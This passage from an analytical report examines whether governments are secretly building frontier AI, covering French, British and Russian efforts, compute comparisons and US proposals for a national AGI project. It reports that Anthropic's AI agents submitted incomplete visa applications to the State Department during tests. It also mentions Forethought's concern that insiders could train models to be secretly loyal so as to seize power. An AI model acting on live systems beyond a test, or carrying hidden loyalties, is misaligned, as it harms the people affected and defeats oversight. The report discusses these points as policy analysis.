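France's Ministry of the Armed Forces signed a first agreement with Mistral, the leading French AI company, in March 2025 and a broader one that December. The second runs for three years, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* reports that Mistral will customise its models with military data and run them on French infrastructure. The ministry also has its own general chatbot service, GenIAl, which uses open models that the ministry replaces regularly. GenIAl had more than 100,000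 users by the end of 2025.

Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, reports that by October 2026 the French defense ministry was using Mistral's models to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, and in work on a robot unit called Pendragon. The ministry and Mistral are also jointly researching robotics and models that handle images as well as text, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). Some of this research may produce models that the public never sees, probably versions of Mistral's technology for particular military jobs.

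### Britain and Russia

The only evidence that Britain is building its own models is a brief mention in +972 Magazine, which said that British intelligence agencies were developing language models but not how large they were, what they were for or whether they were trained from scratch. The evidence for version 3 is better, since British agencies got access to Anthropic's Mythos through the AI Security Institute. GCHQ's history with public-key cryptography is a reason not to rule out a clever small project there, but the government lacks the chips for a large one.

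The public record on Russia is too thin to judge what the state has built in secret. State-controlled Sberbank openly offers a general-purpose model, GigaChat. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used an Nvidia module to choose targets on its own. This report supports version 4. Sanctions make it hard for Russia to import large numbers of AI chips, though the Nvidia module shows that some hardware gets through.

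### How their computing compares with the companies'

American companies have far more known computing power than any state outside the US. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing and the European Union less than 5%. It also found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing, or roughly five million H100-equivalents.

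The table shows how long the 5 × 10^26 run would take if each owner could devote everything listed to it. No owner could do this in practice, so the times are useful only for comparing sizes.

| Computing | H100-equivalents | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all chips | About 5 million | 3 days |
| OpenAI, chips in use at the end of 2025 | About 1.7 million | 9 days |
| All Chinese owners at the end of 2025 | About 1.12 million | 13 days |
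| France, if it spent its whole military AI budget to 2030 on chips | About 46,000 | 10 months |
| Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer | About 5,400 | 7 years |
| Chervonenkis, a leading Russian supercomputer that belongs to Yandex | About 500 | 80 years |
| Asgard, Unit 8200's computers and the PLA's own clusters | Not public | Unknown |

The British and Russian rows each cover a single machine, and both countries certainly have more chips than that. The Chinese row is too broad, because most of the chips it counts belong to companies, and the state's share is unknown. That share is the most important number missing here. If the PLA and the security services had 5,000 H100-equivalents, they could adapt DeepSeek's models and train specialised ones. With 150,000, they could have attempted a model on the scale of the largest runs of 2025. The published procurement records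 would not reveal which was the case.

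## Proposals for a state-run project and the signs of one starting

Several well-connected people have urged the US government to start the kind of national AI project that some people believe already exists. They all assume that the companies are ahead and the government has not begun, which is slight evidence against a secret state-built rival (version 1).

### Three proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *IV. The Project*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to follow soon afterwards.

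Aschenbrenner imagines the companies merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers, rather than the government simply seizing them. The venture would have ties to the Pentagon like Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would help pay for a trillion-dollar cluster of chips. Company staff would still do the work, so this is closer to state direction (version 5) than to version 1.

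His main argument is that Chinese spies could steal a superintelligent model's weights from a private company, and that no company could stop a determined state without help from the intelligence agencies. He also argues that a chief executive shouldn't control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would rush past safety problems, while a single project with a clear lead could slow down.

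The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar proposal that November. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for AI equipment, which would make suppliers fill the project's orders before almost any others. Two commissioners were still promoting the idea in an Axios (2025) interview the following February.

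All 12 commissioners approved the report after receiving classified briefings from the intelligence agencies. They would hardly have made this their first recommendation if those briefings had described an existing project. But the briefing topics they list concern China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, so officials had little reason to mention an American project.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consulting firm Gladstone AI, is the most detailed proposal. It drew on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Because American agencies don't spy on American companies, China might know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does.

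Harris and Harris say a national project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start, because key components come from China and most AI chips from Taiwan. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the companies or hire them. Many of their sources are anonymous and they blacked out parts of the published version, so outsiders can't check the strongest claims.

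### The case against a single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares one Western project with several and concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

Forethought's main worry is concentration of power. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell their best models widely, and their experts can expose one another's misconduct. A single project could keep its best models to itself. An insider could more easily train them to be secretly loyal to one person or group, which might then use them to seize power. Laws could forbid this, but Forethought doubts that such a powerful project would have to obey them.

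Aschenbrenner worries about power too, but he trusts courts, elections and military traditions more than he trusts company boards. The main question is whether those institutions could restrain officials with far better AI than anyone else. Harris and Harris support a national effort but share some of Forethought's doubts. They warn that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for it.

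A national project might also provoke China to centralise its own work, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan, which could shrink the American lead. A government that had sold the project to voters as a race would find it hard to slow down for safety, which Aschenbrenner hopes it would do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has already rejected a proposal for a coordinated slowdown among the companies, saying no American should think it "a good strategy" (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

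A single project might not be faster either. Pooling the companies' chips would help, but Forethought expects more bureaucracy and less innovation. Secrecy would make this worse, since researchers couldn't discuss problems with outsiders. Aschenbrenner himself notes that Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to foresee the atomic bomb, thought officials had delayed its development by at least a year.

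Security is the best argument for a single project, which would have fewer systems to defend and probably better protection. Forethought replies that such a project would also attract more serious attacks, and that the government could protect several companies instead. Forethought concedes that it could be wrong if only a centralised project can be made secure enough.

Forethought also disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that some form of government project is inevitable, at least if that means a single project. It argues that two developers can split the market and both make money if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and that the government can meet its own needs through contracts. The dates Aschenbrenner predicted haven't passed yet, but events so far fit Forethought's view better, because the Pentagon has signed separate agreements with eight companies and hasn't tried to merge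 them.

### How large a national project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimated the largest training run that such a project could complete by the end of 2027. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, a share equal to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA spent about 0.8%, equivalent to $244 billion, at the peak of the Apollo programme.

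Berg and Ho assumed Apollo-sized spending for three years, with 80% of it going on hardware. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second for each dollar, and they expected new chips to improve on this by 30% a year. The total computing speed would be

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × (2.44 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second.

If the chips ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, with 8-bit numbers doubling the rate, they would complete about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and pooled the American share of the chips, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a somewhat larger run. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run considered earlier.

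Berg and Ho's estimate of the power needed, 7.4 gigawatts, looks too low. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 27 million H100s would draw about 35 gigawatts. Berg and Ho reasonably assume that chips become 40% more efficient each year. But they also seem to count only 40% of the power because the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, and a chip working at that speed can still draw most of its full power. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity they expected in 2027, so power could be a serious obstacle after all.

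They also acknowledge that a war over Taiwan might lead the government to start the project but would cut off its supply of chips. They add that developers normally work up to a large training run through smaller ones, which takes time however much money they have.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, three times the yearly budget of Berg and Ho's hypothetical project, though some of that money goes abroad or to things other than AI. The United States may also have the chips sooner than Berg and Ho projected. If the world's stock tripled in 2026 from about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the United States still hosts three quarters of it, the country now has about 45 million.

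No company has put anywhere near that many chips into one run. The earlier extrapolation gave about 3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest runs of December 2026, roughly 1/67 of Berg and Ho's figure. A national project could therefore grow quickly by taking over chips that companies already own, but it could not do so secretly, because millions of customers would notice that their service had got worse.

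### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI, not a laboratory. A few days earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Clayton chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names the three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Riley adds that Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, while former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks advise from outside the government.

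Under its charter, the Force must plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force formally adopted the charter at its first meeting on 15 October. The Force has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due around 12 February 2027 if the count began at that meeting. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and possible harm from overregulation. The Force may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches.

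CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force set up three committees at its first meeting. Michael's committee deals with incident reports from AI companies, Kupor's with critical infrastructure and Ferguson's with law enforcement. The president's science advisers will study the risks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

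The task force has done similar work since then. Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, and Clayton said officials told the company to help fix the affected systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he cited this as a reason to consider making reports of such incidents compulsory. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that by early December, AI companies had told officials that an independent committee to oversee their internal safety checks should meet by 31 January.

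None of these tasks involves training a model. Nobody has announced chips, researchers or a research budget for the Force, and the officials who lead it have other full-time jobs. When the Justice Department launched its task force, Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The February report could still recommend a national project, which would matter much more than the Force itself.

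The Pentagon has also renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programmes and contracts continue unchanged, so the new name alone does not show that the Pentagon has built a superintelligent model.

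### Signs that the situation had changed

An online prediction market, *“Manhattan Project” for AGI before 2029?*, gives criteria for testing Aschenbrenner's forecast. A project counts only if it is mainly for national security, moves at least 200 researchers to a secure site and involves a trillion-dollar outlay on computing. The criteria are fair for settling a bet, but a trillion dollars is far too high a threshold for an early warning, since the cluster for the 5 × 10^26 run would cost about $7 billion.

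The table below uses lower thresholds, which are judgments rather than measurements. Lower thresholds produce more false alarms. If each of the six signs had a 10% chance of appearing in any year for innocent reasons, at least one would appear in about 47% of years.

Two signs together would be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a project starts in a given year, and that each sign has a 60% chance of appearing if one does and a 10% chance if not. One sign raises the probability to 16%, and two raise it to 53%. This calculation assumes the signs are independent. A crisis over Taiwan could produce both emergency orders and a rush of researchers into defence work without any national project, in which case the second sign would add little evidence.

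The signs involving money, people and chips would have to appear first, and a surprising cyber operation could come only after a model worked. The first four signs could also show that the state had begun directing the companies (version 5), so they wouldn't by themselves establish version 1.

| Sign | Position in December 2026 | Threshold that would matter | Innocent explanation | Where to look |
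|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress pays for a national project | Congress hasn't approved the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure | More than $10 billion for computing, with an instruction to pretrain a general-purpose model | The Pentagon needs chips to run companies' models | Spending bills, committee reports, the Force's February report |
| Emergency production powers used on AI companies | No publicly known DX rating for an AI project. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to demand information from AI companies, but not to take over their production | A DX rating for one AI project, or an order that makes a company hand over chips or train a model | A war or a shortage of power equipment. The Pentagon routinely uses a lower priority rating, "DO" | Federal Register, the Pentagon's list of DX programmes, company filings |
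| Large chip orders without a named buyer | About a million H100-equivalents unexplained at the end of 2025, probably more now | One unidentified buyer with 150,000 H100-equivalents, or about a million for a rival to the models of 2027 | Small cloud providers, foreign governments, or a company hiding its plans from competitors. Nvidia's filings don't name all its large customers | Epoch AI's ownership data, chip makers' filings, building permits |
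| Senior researchers leaving together for cleared work | No visible gap, although hundreds of people change jobs in a normal year | 50 people with experience of the largest training runs leaving within six months for unnamed employers, or 200 within a year | A start-up that hasn't announced itself, or contracts that delay a move to a competitor | Professional networking sites, authors' names on papers, job advertisements that ask for both a clearance and experience of large training runs |
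| Companies' releases stop while their data centres stay full | New models every few weeks or months, with some withheld | Two leading companies release nothing better for six months, give no reason, and don't use the extra computing for customers | A safety pause, a failed training run, or heavy demand for existing models | Release notes, satellite images of cooling equipment, cloud prices, customers' usage limits |
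| Unexplained advances in cyber operations | The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos, so a very good attack may come from a company's model | Several attacks that outside experts, using the best restricted company models, can't reproduce | Skilled human hackers, purchased software flaws, or a newer company model | Security firms' investigations, copies of the attack code, test results from Britain's AI Security Institute |
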